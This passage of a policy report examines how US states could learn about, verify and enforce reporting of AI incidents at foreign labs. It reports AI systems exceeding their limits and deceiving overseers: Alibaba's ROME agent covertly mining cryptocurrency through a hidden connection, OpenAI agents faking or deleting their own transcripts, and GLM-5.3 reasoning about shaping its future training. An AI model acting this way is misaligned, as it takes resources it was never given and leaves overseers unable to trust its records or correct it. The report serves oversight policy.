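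Neither AI law requires victims to report anything. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but this helps only when the attacker takes certain kinds of data, and a company can disclose a breach without knowing whether an AI model was responsible. A victim that suspects an AI model can use the public portal, where its report has the same standing as any other tip.

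For a model that its developer has never offered, this route works only if the model or a stolen copy harms someone outside the lab. The technician with the broken wrist knows which model was responsible, but is more likely to tell a doctor and a labour inspector than an office in Sacramento. If a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, there may be no other victim to complain.

### What foreign labs have published themselves

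Researchers sometimes describe an incident in a technical paper, though they have no legal duty to do so. *Let It Flow*, published in December 2025 by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, is mainly about how to train an AI agent called ROME to write and run code. A subsection on safety data describes what happened during some training runs.

Early one morning, a firewall run by Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed that an outsider had broken in or that someone had misconfigured the servers, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running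 code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the team's chips to mining. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

This was not a reportable incident under either state's law. ROME is almost certainly far below the computing threshold. The paper compares it with "larger models exceeding 100B parameters", so it must have fewer than 100 billion, and to reach the threshold at that size it would have needed at least five times as much training data as DeepSeek used for V4. The paper mentions no injuries, and although the mining happened "quietly", it doesn't describe the agent trying to deceive the team.

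The case is still good evidence that a foreign lab can have the kind of accident that worries American officials, and that the public can learn about it from the lab itself. But it also shows that this route is slow and unreliable. The paper doesn't date the events, so readers can't tell how long the team waited to report them. Neither its title nor its abstract mentions them. In July 2026, seven months after the paper came out, KQED wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED may not have counted the team as a frontier developer, or may have missed the passage.

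The team also had a reason to publish because it was releasing ROME for anyone to use and wanted other researchers to adopt its methods. A lab that keeps a model to itself has much less reason to write a paper about the model's training.

A cloud provider is another possible source. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the problem before the researchers noticed it. If a foreign lab rented its servers from an American cloud company, that company might see similar alerts and could send a tip to Cal OES. But it would first have to realise that a model was responsible, and even the researchers initially mistook the traffic for an ordinary security problem.

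An older European case became public because someone posted a model's weights online. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed it resembled the models of the French company Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model.

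Neither state law existed then, and neither would have required a report. With about 70 billion parameters, Miqu was also almost certainly far below the computing threshold, and the leak is not known to have hurt anyone. The story came out quickly for two reasons that wouldn't apply to most thefts from a secretive lab. The leaker gave the model away, whereas a thief who wanted to exploit it would have kept it hidden. Users could also compare it with models Mistral had already released, which they couldn't have done if the company had never offered anything similar.

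### Incident databases and news monitoring

A state office could also watch public catalogues for foreign incidents. The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of each event on one page. Its entry for the Hugging Face breach links to three company statements, eight news articles and a technical reconstruction by outside researchers. The editors added a timeline and had to infer the incident's date from Hugging Face's account.

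An ordinary database entry must be based on something already published elsewhere. People may submit a "variant", an event with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already in the database, even if nobody has reported it publicly. The first accident with an unknown model in Seoul wouldn't qualify as a variant.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically collects and classifies AI incidents from news sources around the world as the stories appear. If a Korean newspaper reported that a robot had injured a technician, an official in Albany who would never have seen the paper could learn of the story through the monitor. But because the monitor relies on the news, it could easily miss a passage like the one in *Let It Flow* until a journalist wrote about it.

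News coverage can also come months after an incident. Reuters didn't connect OpenAI to the May hijacking of a German website until early September. If the incident had been reportable, both states' reporting deadlines would have passed long before then.

Outside investigators can sometimes find out more than the developer has disclosed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face created nearly a million shortened web links, and on 25 September researchers at Parse published a detailed reconstruction of the agents' actions. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. Investigators could use the same methods on a silent foreign lab's agents if those agents had left traces on the open internet. They could not use them to learn about a model that had deceived its developer inside a closed network in Seoul.

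## Information held by other governments

A foreign lab that has not reported an accident to California may already have reported it to its own government or to a regulator in another market where it sells its models. The European AI Office, for example, could have a detailed report on an accident in Seoul before officials in California or New York hear of it. The states would receive that report only if the authority holding it had the legal power and a reason to share it.

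### What developers must tell Brussels

Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm guide from act legal, quotes this text.

The act presumes that a model is powerful enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models individually. By the estimates given earlier, Kimi K3 would be above the European threshold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be just below it before counting any fine-tuning. The AI Office could therefore receive reports about Chinese models that neither state's law covers.

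The duty applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A Seoul lab has to report if it has customers in Berlin, but not if it sells only in Korea and California. The act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The Commission accepts a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to show compliance. The code adds deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

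| Event | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, but only if it fits one of the four categories | 72 hours, with the same limit |
| Theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, but only if someone is hurt | 72 hours, but only if someone is hurt |
| Death caused by loss of control | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The code's deadline for reporting theft could matter most to an American state. In the earlier example, a contractor's theft from a lab in Seoul in March led to a patient's death in September. If the stolen model had been on sale in Europe and the lab followed the code, the lab would have had to tell Brussels within five days of discovering the theft. It would not have had to report anything to California or New York until it learned of the death six months later.

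A European report also contains far more than the four items the states require. The initial report must cover, to the extent the provider knows them, the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its role, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider must then send updates every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a template for these reports and stresses that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

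In the test cases, the AI Office would probably receive reports about the model on sale, if the lab also sold it in Europe, and about the free download, since releasing a model can count as placing it on the market even if it is free. The office has a weaker claim to reports about a model the lab has held back, and usually none about a model kept at home. It is therefore least likely to know about the accidents that are also hardest for the states to discover. The exception is a lab in Paris that sells its model only in Europe. That lab would have to report to the AI Office but would probably owe neither state a report.

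### What Brussels learned in 2026

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and the three intrusions by Anthropic's models. The AI Office has had powers to enforce these rules only since August, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry the first test of their enforcement.

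*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the summer's incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether an incident must be reported could depend on its link to the EU market. The attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued more easily that it did not have to report the incident.

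OpenAI's filings don't make the duty much clearer. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one report that the act may not have required. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on the flooding of RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's article, *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Commission's questions to the two companies were still in the news on 24 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

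OpenAI has many European customers and can afford good lawyers. If the AI Office has to press even OpenAI for details, a smaller lab in Seoul with a few customers in Berlin may well not report at all.

### Could a state obtain a European report?

Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU, provided that they have a confidentiality arrangement. They think such sharing is in the interest of the United States and its close allies, and would add little regulatory cost.

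They write about arrangements between countries, but the article doesn't clearly require the authority to be a national one. DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which is a regulator. Cal OES is less clearly one because it is a disaster-response agency, so the Commission might prefer to deal with California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53.

The US Constitution also bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Courts haven't required consent for every arrangement. California and Quebec agreed to link their carbon markets without Congress's approval, and in 2020 a federal trial court rejected the federal government's challenge to the agreement. California's privacy agency signed a declaration of cooperation with its French counterpart in 2024.

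A narrow arrangement to exchange incident reports looks more like these than like a treaty, so a state could probably join one. But one trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the federal government might object again, particularly if it was negotiating its own arrangement with the EU.

State law could be a bigger obstacle. The Commission would need to know that its documents would stay confidential, but each state's exemption from public-records requests covers reports that developers submit under that state's own law. A report that a lab filed with the Commission, and the Commission then forwarded, wouldn't clearly qualify. Officials might be able to use a more general exemption, such as one for trade secrets, but the Commission would probably want a firmer guarantee.

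The EU might also want something in return. New York could offer its incident reports, because DIGIT is allowed to send them to "other governmental entities". SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the permitted recipients, so California would have much less to offer.

If the EU made a confidentiality arrangement with the US federal government rather than with the states, the states might gain nothing from it. Such arrangements often forbid the recipient to pass documents on, so a federal official who had a European report might not be allowed to show it to Cal OES.

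### What Chinese labs must report

A lab in Hangzhou may have to report an incident to Chinese officials within hours. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect that November. The measures apply to companies that build or run networks in China, or provide services over them. They have no computing threshold and no exception for AI, so a lab that runs its own servers has to comply.

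The measures divide incidents into four grades. For the three most serious, an ordinary company must notify its provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. An incident reaches the third grade if it causes direct economic losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

These rules cover harm to networks, information systems and data, so they are a poor match for the American definition of an incident. If thieves copied an unreleased model from the lab's servers, the lab would probably have to report the theft under China's rules even if nobody was hurt, provided officials counted the value of the weights as a direct loss. But if a model ignored a command to stop and a robot arm broke a technician's wrist, that might not count as a cybersecurity incident.

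Deception would often fall in between. A model that falsified its activity logs would damage the company's data, but perhaps not badly enough to reach the third grade. The same might be true of an agent that secretly mined cryptocurrency, as Alibaba's ROME did.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't fill this gap, because they require providers to report illegal content they discover rather than safety incidents. They also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, such as a lab that keeps a model for its own researchers.

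The reporting measures send all this information to Chinese authorities and create no channel for sharing it with foreign ones. Other rules discourage a lab from reporting to California directly. Regulations from 2021 prohibit giving details of an undisclosed software vulnerability to foreign organisations, except the maker of the affected product. If the thieves had used such a flaw, the lab couldn't explain it to Cal OES. It could still fill in the four required items without describing the flaw, but Chinese officials might treat the whole incident as a state secret. A separate law also restricts giving data to foreign courts and law enforcement agencies. A cautious lab would consult its own government before reporting to California.

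### The channel between Beijing and Washington

The Chinese government could tell the American government about an incident directly. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. China's State Council confirmed the agreement in almost the same words but used the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds no detail about how the channel would work.

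Neither government has explained which incidents are serious enough to report through the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

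A hotline between two national governments is useful in an international emergency. If a Chinese model had escaped and was attacking American hospitals, the Chinese government might well call, since staying silent could make it look responsible for the attack. It has little reason to call about a technician in China breaking a wrist, or about a model that deceived its developer inside a closed network.

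### What Washington would have to tell a state

If a warning did reach the federal government, no federal law appears to require officials to tell California or New York. Federal agencies voluntarily share many warnings about cyberattacks with the states. They would have good reason to alert California if hospitals in Fresno were in danger, but much less reason to mention a foreign accident that posed no immediate threat to Californians.

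The federal office with the most relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI can learn a lot about five American-owned developers' models before release through voluntary testing agreements, but these don't require a lab in Seoul to report an accident. CAISI has also tested DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, but testing a published model doesn't reveal what went wrong inside the company that made it.

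American intelligence agencies may know about accidents that no lab has reported, but they would probably classify that information. Some state officials have federal security clearances, which make them eligible to see classified information but don't oblige an agency to share it. A state can also request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, like any member of the public, but the act exempts classified and confidential business information.

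For news of an incident at a lab in Hangzhou to reach California, the lab has to report it to Chinese officials, they have to recognise that an AI model was responsible, the Chinese government has to decide to use the channel, and the US government has to decide to tell California. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones had, California would hear about 24% of such incidents. The real chances are unknown, and 70% seems generous for the last two steps if the accident stays inside one company.

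Information can move more easily in the other direction, since both states may send their incident reports to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena favour this because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies promised to improve the sharing of warnings. The French presidency published their declaration as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The version on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems".

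The declaration's details are much weaker than that commitment. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline for any of this and doesn't specify who must warn whom.

The declaration is usefully broader than the state laws because it covers "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include a stolen model that nobody has yet used to injure anyone. It also envisages warnings between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments.

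Published lists of the signatories differ. Government.nl lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. South Korea isn't on either list.

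The United States has made no promise under the declaration to receive warnings or pass them on, because it didn't sign, and neither California nor New York is a party. Companies might be a better route for warnings. For example, Mistral could tell OpenAI, in San Francisco, that someone had stolen one of Mistral's models in Paris. SB 53 wouldn't require OpenAI to tell Cal OES, because developers must report only incidents involving their own models. OpenAI could still report the theft through the public portal, but Cal OES wouldn't have to read the report.

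The French AI safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc's outlet that the declaration has no means of enforcement. That seems right for incident reporting, because a lab that signed the declaration and then kept an accident secret would risk embarrassment but no penalty under it.

### Passing reports between states

A foreign lab might report to one state and not the other. Suppose a lab in Tokyo sells a model in New York but has no customers in California. It loses control of the model, someone is injured as a result, and the lab reports the injury to DIGIT. The report would be useful to Cal OES, and New York's law allows DIGIT to share it. California's law gives Cal OES less freedom to share its reports with New York.

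| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pass reports on | Cal OES or the attorney general | DIGIT |
| What they may pass on | Incident reports and certain reports from employees | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Who may receive them | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
| Risks to trade secrets and security | Officials must strongly consider them | DIGIT may consider them |
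| Confidentiality after sharing | No separate rule for shared copies | Exempt from New York's public-records law |

"Appropriate state agencies" probably means California's own, since the phrase comes after the state's Legislature and Governor. A lawyer could argue that DIGIT is also a state agency, but Cal OES would take a risk by sending New York a confidential report on that basis. New York's legislature gave DIGIT much more freedom. DIGIT may consider, among other things, how severe an incident was, whether the danger continues and whether governments need to coordinate.

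This difference matters most for unreleased foreign models. New York's territorial clause usually excludes them, while SB 53 may cover them if the lab does business in California. California is therefore more likely than New York to receive a report about a Seoul lab's unreleased model, but it has less power to share that report.

New York's confidentiality rule also has a gap, because the state can exempt a shared report from its own public-records law but not from California's. If DIGIT sent California a copy, California's law would determine whether a journalist could obtain it. SB 53's exemption was written for reports filed with California, so it might not cover a copy sent by New York. DIGIT would be wise to get a written confidentiality agreement before sending anything.

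States may not need a new system to exchange the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have. The idea suits New York because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator. Narayan is mainly concerned that serious risks may emerge before a release, because labs run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

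A secure platform would solve a technical problem, but it wouldn't change what each state is allowed to share. Cal OES isn't a financial regulator, so it would presumably need special access or have to receive the reports through another Californian agency. DIGIT can also share only what developers have sent it, and a lab in Seoul that has held back a model may have sent it nothing.

Illinois will become another possible source when its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Arnold and Llerena, the law defines a critical safety incident the same way California and New York do, so it won't produce reports of thefts or escapes that cause no harm. But it requires third-party evaluations, which CSIS notes are optional in those states. If the law applied to a foreign lab, an outside evaluator might notice an accident that the lab had failed to report.

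Illinois might not be able to pass that information on. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what officials can share about companies' internal use of models, and warn that such information is much less useful if "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". California has a similar problem, because its list of documents that officials may share omits the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to Cal OES. Those summaries could describe worrying behaviour at a foreign lab that never became a reportable incident.

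### Why only a federal rule can replace a state report

Both states let a developer meet the reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state office has designated as equivalent or stricter. In New York, the rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that chooses this option violates the RAISE Act if it breaks the designated federal rule, and a large developer could face a fine. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, for instance because Congress has weakened it. Congress hasn't yet passed a law on reporting AI incidents that either state could designate.

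A European or Korean rule can't qualify, however strict it is, because both statutes refer only to federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, and "federal" in an American statute refers to the US government. Oddly, DIGIT could therefore designate a nonbinding federal guidance document but not Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding law.

Reasonable arguments support the limit. Breaking a designated rule also violates New York's law, so if Article 55 were designated, a New York judge might have to decide whether a Korean company had complied with European law. Reports under a European rule would also go to officials in Brussels rather than to American officials, who could at least warn the states. The EU could also amend its rules without considering their effect on New York.

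Article 55 might fail the equivalence test anyway. It covers more kinds of harm than New York's law, but under the code a developer has ten days to report a death, while New York allows 72 hours. Whether a broader rule with a slower deadline is "substantially equivalent" would be a matter of judgment. The European rule would more easily meet California's 15-day deadline.

More simply, legislators could let a foreign lab submit a copy of its European report instead of the state's form, by the state's deadline. Under the present law, a lab can already reuse most of the text, but it would need to add why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use. If the incident involved a death, the lab would also have to send the New York version about a week before the European one was due.

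## How a state could check a report and compel answers

Suppose the lab in Seoul decides to report to California that an unreleased model ignored a command to stop and broke a technician's wrist in Busan. Cal OES must review the report, but SB 53 gives the agency no way to find out whether the account is true or complete.

Neither statute defines "review". SB 53's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, doesn't allow Cal OES to enter a laboratory, demand activity logs or question staff. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT none of these powers either. Officials can still ask a lab questions. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must give DIGIT the names of contacts responsible for "receiving inquiries", but the act doesn't require those contacts to reply.

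After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public accounts left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A developer could include all four required items in its report without answering any of these questions. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities should have investigative powers because they often won't know what information they need until after a serious event.

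The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Cal OES could cite this finding to argue that its review may include follow-up questions, but a finding about the law's purpose can't oblige a developer to answer them.

New York can improve on this by regulation. Under section 1429 of the RAISE Act, DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". DIGIT could require a second report within, say, 60 days, giving the location, a timeline, the cause and a list of the surviving logs. It could also try to make developers preserve those logs, which neither statute requires. A rule probably couldn't let DIGIT search a building or question an engineer under oath, because section 1429 mentions only reporting and publication.

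Both statutes also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A large developer that knowingly hid a continuing danger in its report could be fined, but officials would first have to discover the lie.

### Subpoenas from the attorneys general

The attorneys general have broader powers under older laws. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The attorney general, who heads the Department of Justice, can use this power to demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the demand.

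The attorney general could demand answers without proof of an incident. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which California courts have followed, the US Supreme Court wrote that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must still be reasonably specific and relevant. The director of Cal OES might argue that, as a department head, they have the same power, but Cal OES is part of the Governor's office and the argument appears untested.

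New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business. One unreported accident might not qualify, although the section counts conduct affecting more than one person as repeated. Another part of section 63, which allows inquiries into public safety with the governor's approval, fits a runaway model better. The superintendent of financial services, who oversees DIGIT, can also issue subpoenas, but a lab could dispute the use of that power because legislators wrote it for financial regulation and put the RAISE Act in a different body of law.

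These powers matter because requests without legal force often fail, even against an American company. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the breach, "to little avail". EconoTimes reports that New York's new AI enforcement unit will assist other investigators in the attorney general's office. The unit may therefore draw on their experience with subpoenas.

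### Serving papers and taking evidence abroad

A subpoena works because a court can punish anyone who ignores it. If a lab has no staff or property in the United States, a court has few ways to punish it. The court also can't order an engineer in Busan who has no connection with the state to testify.

Even delivering a lawsuit abroad can take months. The Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty whose members include the United States, South Korea, China, Japan and France, sets out how to deliver legal papers in civil or commercial cases. The state would normally send a translated copy to a central authority in the lab's country, which delivers it to the lab. South Korea and China object to delivery by post. If no proof of delivery arrives within six months, despite every reasonable effort to get it, an American judge may rule in the lab's absence.

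The foreign government can refuse to deliver the papers if it thinks delivery would infringe its sovereignty or security. China's justice ministry refused to deliver Missouri's lawsuit against the Chinese government and other defendants over the COVID-19 pandemic. A federal judge allowed other methods of delivery, and in 2025 awarded Missouri about $24 billion after the defendants failed to appear. China rejected the judgment. The case differs from a dispute over a missing report because Missouri was suing a government over an enormous loss, but it shows that a default judgment may achieve little.

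Gathering evidence abroad is harder than delivering papers there. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, a court can ask a foreign court to question a witness or obtain documents, but only for judicial proceedings that have begun or are contemplated. An attorney general who only wanted to check whether a Korean lab had told the truth, without contemplating a case, couldn't use the treaty. Cal OES and DIGIT couldn't use it either, because only a judicial authority can send a request.

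Many members of the convention, including South Korea, China and France, also restrict requests for documents before trial. Typically the request must identify the documents and explain their connection to the case. An American investigator might want every log from the robotics workshop in March, but may not know enough about the lab's systems to identify specific documents. Japan hasn't joined the convention, so a request to Tokyo would have to go through diplomatic channels.

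An American court with jurisdiction over a foreign lab can order it to disclose evidence without going through the Hague Evidence Convention. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft makers refused to hand over documents after a crash in Iowa, citing a French law that prohibits disclosure outside treaty channels. The Supreme Court held that the treaty's procedures were optional and that the French law didn't remove an American court's power to order disclosure. Judges must still weigh the other country's interests, the importance of the evidence and whether it is available elsewhere.

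### Chinese restrictions on handing over data

A lab in Hangzhou could face punishment at home for obeying a California subpoena. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The government can fine violators up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and, in serious cases, may close the business. It can also fine managers personally.

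The article would clearly cover logs that a lab kept in Hangzhou and sent to California's attorney general. It is less clear whether it covers an ordinary incident report to Cal OES, which can't fine anyone. DIGIT looks more like a law enforcement body because it can impose some penalties. The article wouldn't cover logs that the lab stored outside China, such as on servers in Virginia used for American customers, although other Chinese rules might.

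Chinese officials can refuse approval without giving a reason that an American court would accept. If they classified the accident as a state secret, the lab's managers could be prosecuted for describing it. China's secrecy law covers science and technology as well as military matters, so an accident with the country's most capable model could easily fall within it.

An American court might punish the lab anyway. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), a Chinese state-owned company refused to reveal its assets, saying that Chinese secrecy law prohibited disclosure. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld a fine of $10,000 for each day the company refused. Such a fine would put pressure on a lab with valuable business in California, but a lab with no American business would probably find it much safer to disobey the American court than its own government.

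### Labs with an American subsidiary

A foreign lab is easier to investigate if it owns a company in the United States. Suppose the Seoul lab has a sales subsidiary in San Jose. California can question the subsidiary's employees, demand its records and ask a court to punish it if it refuses.

The subsidiary may also make it easier to serve the parent with a lawsuit. In *Volkswagen v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to serve the German carmaker through its American subsidiary, because Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent's agent and nobody had to send papers abroad. A California appeals court reached a similar result for Yamaha's Japanese parent in 2009. Serving the parent this way doesn't settle whether the court has personal jurisdiction over it.

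Staff at a sales office in San Jose, however, may know nothing about an accident in Busan. A subsidiary only has to produce documents that it possesses or controls, and it usually can't order its parent to hand over the lab's files. The state would have a better chance of getting evidence if the subsidiary's engineers used the unreleased model, or if the lab had warned them about it. Even an internal message telling sales staff not to discuss the accident would help, because it would show that the lab knew of the accident by the date the message was sent.

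### Collecting a fine

Suppose California wins and a judge fines the lab $1 million. A Korean court probably wouldn't help collect the money, because courts generally refuse to enforce another government's penalties. California's law on recognising foreign judgments also excludes fines, so if Korea fined a San Francisco developer for hiding an accident in Busan, a California court wouldn't enforce the fine under that law.

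The state would have to find something the lab owned in the United States, such as a bank account, its shares in a subsidiary or money that American customers owed it. It couldn't simply empty the subsidiary's bank account, because the law treats the subsidiary as a separate company from the lab. If 40,000 Californians each paid the lab $20 a month through an American payment company, the state could seize $800,000 a month and collect the maximum fine in less than two months.

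The threat of losing customers may be more useful than the fine. Section 63(12) lets New York's attorney general ask a court to stop illegal business activity, and an order that restricted sales in the state could cost a successful lab far more than $1 million. A judge might find such an order excessive for one missing report, but less excessive if the lab had also ignored a court order to provide the information.

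None of this would help much against a lab that only gives its model away or keeps it in its home country. Such a lab may have no American customers, no subsidiary and no money for the state to seize.

### The evidence for each kind of incident

What an investigator needs depends on the kind of incident. The lab holds the most important evidence for most of them.

| Incident | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it |
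|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights that hurts someone | The stolen copy, the original weights, access logs and medical records | Whoever finds the copy, the lab, its cloud provider and the hospital |
| Loss of control that hurts someone | Instructions to the model, its actions, attempts to stop it and records of the injury | The lab or user running the model, the victim and local inspectors |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Records of casualties or damage, and of what the model contributed | Victims, insurers, local authorities, and the lab or user |
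| Deception of the developer | Complete transcripts, the design of any test, and logs the model couldn't alter | The lab, and sometimes its cloud provider |

If a model's weights are stolen, investigators who recover the copy can compare it with the original. This is simple if the thief hasn't changed the file. Software computes a hash, a short string of characters, from each file, and matching hashes show that the files are identical. The lab can give officials the hash without revealing the weights, because nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

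Any change to the file produces a different hash, so the hashes won't match if the thief has even rounded the weights to make the model cheaper to run. Investigators would then have to compare the weights themselves. If two labs trained their models independently, the correlation between corresponding weights should be close to zero. In a layer with a million weights, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.001, which is one divided by the square root of a million. A correlation of 0.99 would be overwhelming evidence that the models had a common origin.

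A skilled thief can rearrange a network's internal units without changing its behaviour, so investigators may have to match up the units before comparing the networks. Even a common origin doesn't prove theft, since both companies might have started from the same free model.

If the stolen model was unreleased, only the lab has the original. Outsiders could compare the copy's answers with those of the lab's public models, but a resemblance would be weak evidence because one company can train a model on another's answers. A lab that wanted to deny the theft could supply the wrong file for comparison. DIGIT could reduce that risk by asking large developers to deposit a hash of each frontier model in advance, if its rulemaking power extends that far. This would work only for models that the RAISE Act covers and that the lab admits to having.

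Matching weights wouldn't show who took them or when, so investigators would also need the lab's access logs or its cloud provider's traffic records. At one byte per weight, a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro occupies 1.6 terabytes, and a provider that keeps good records may notice a transfer of that size.

Proving loss of control requires both records of the injury and the lab's logs. In the Busan example, hospital records would prove the broken wrist, and a Korean labour inspector might have photographed the robot arm, but neither would show why the arm moved. If the lab's logs show that an employee pressed the stop button at 10:02:14 and the model sent another movement command five seconds later, the operator had lost control of the model. If they show that an employee ordered the movement, this was an ordinary industrial accident.

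When a model hacks somebody outside the lab, the victim's records can show when the intrusion began and which commands the model used. Investigators would still need the lab's logs to tell whether the model acted against its instructions or an employee ordered the attack. Similarly, catastrophic harm such as fifty casualties would be obvious, but officials might need a user's conversations with the model to know whether it gave expert help or merely repeated a textbook.

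Deception is the hardest to prove, because the model may have falsified the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents at OpenAI had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. They developed a technique that made a transcript show one command when the agent had run another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it small in scale. An official who received only those transcripts could get a false account, so records from a system the model can't reach, such as a cloud provider's firewall, are especially valuable.

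Investigators would also need to know whether the deception happened in a test designed to elicit it. The best evidence would be the test's written plan, dated before the incident, and the instructions the model received. It may be impossible to establish whether the model thought it was being tested. On its alignment research site, OpenAI describes models whose elaborate reasoning about how they would be graded made this difficult to tell. OpenAI could read the complete reasoning, while a state official would probably have only a short summary from the lab.

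### What outsiders can learn from downloadable weights

Outsiders can investigate an open-weight model without the developer's permission. For example, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published in October 2026, Apollo reported that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

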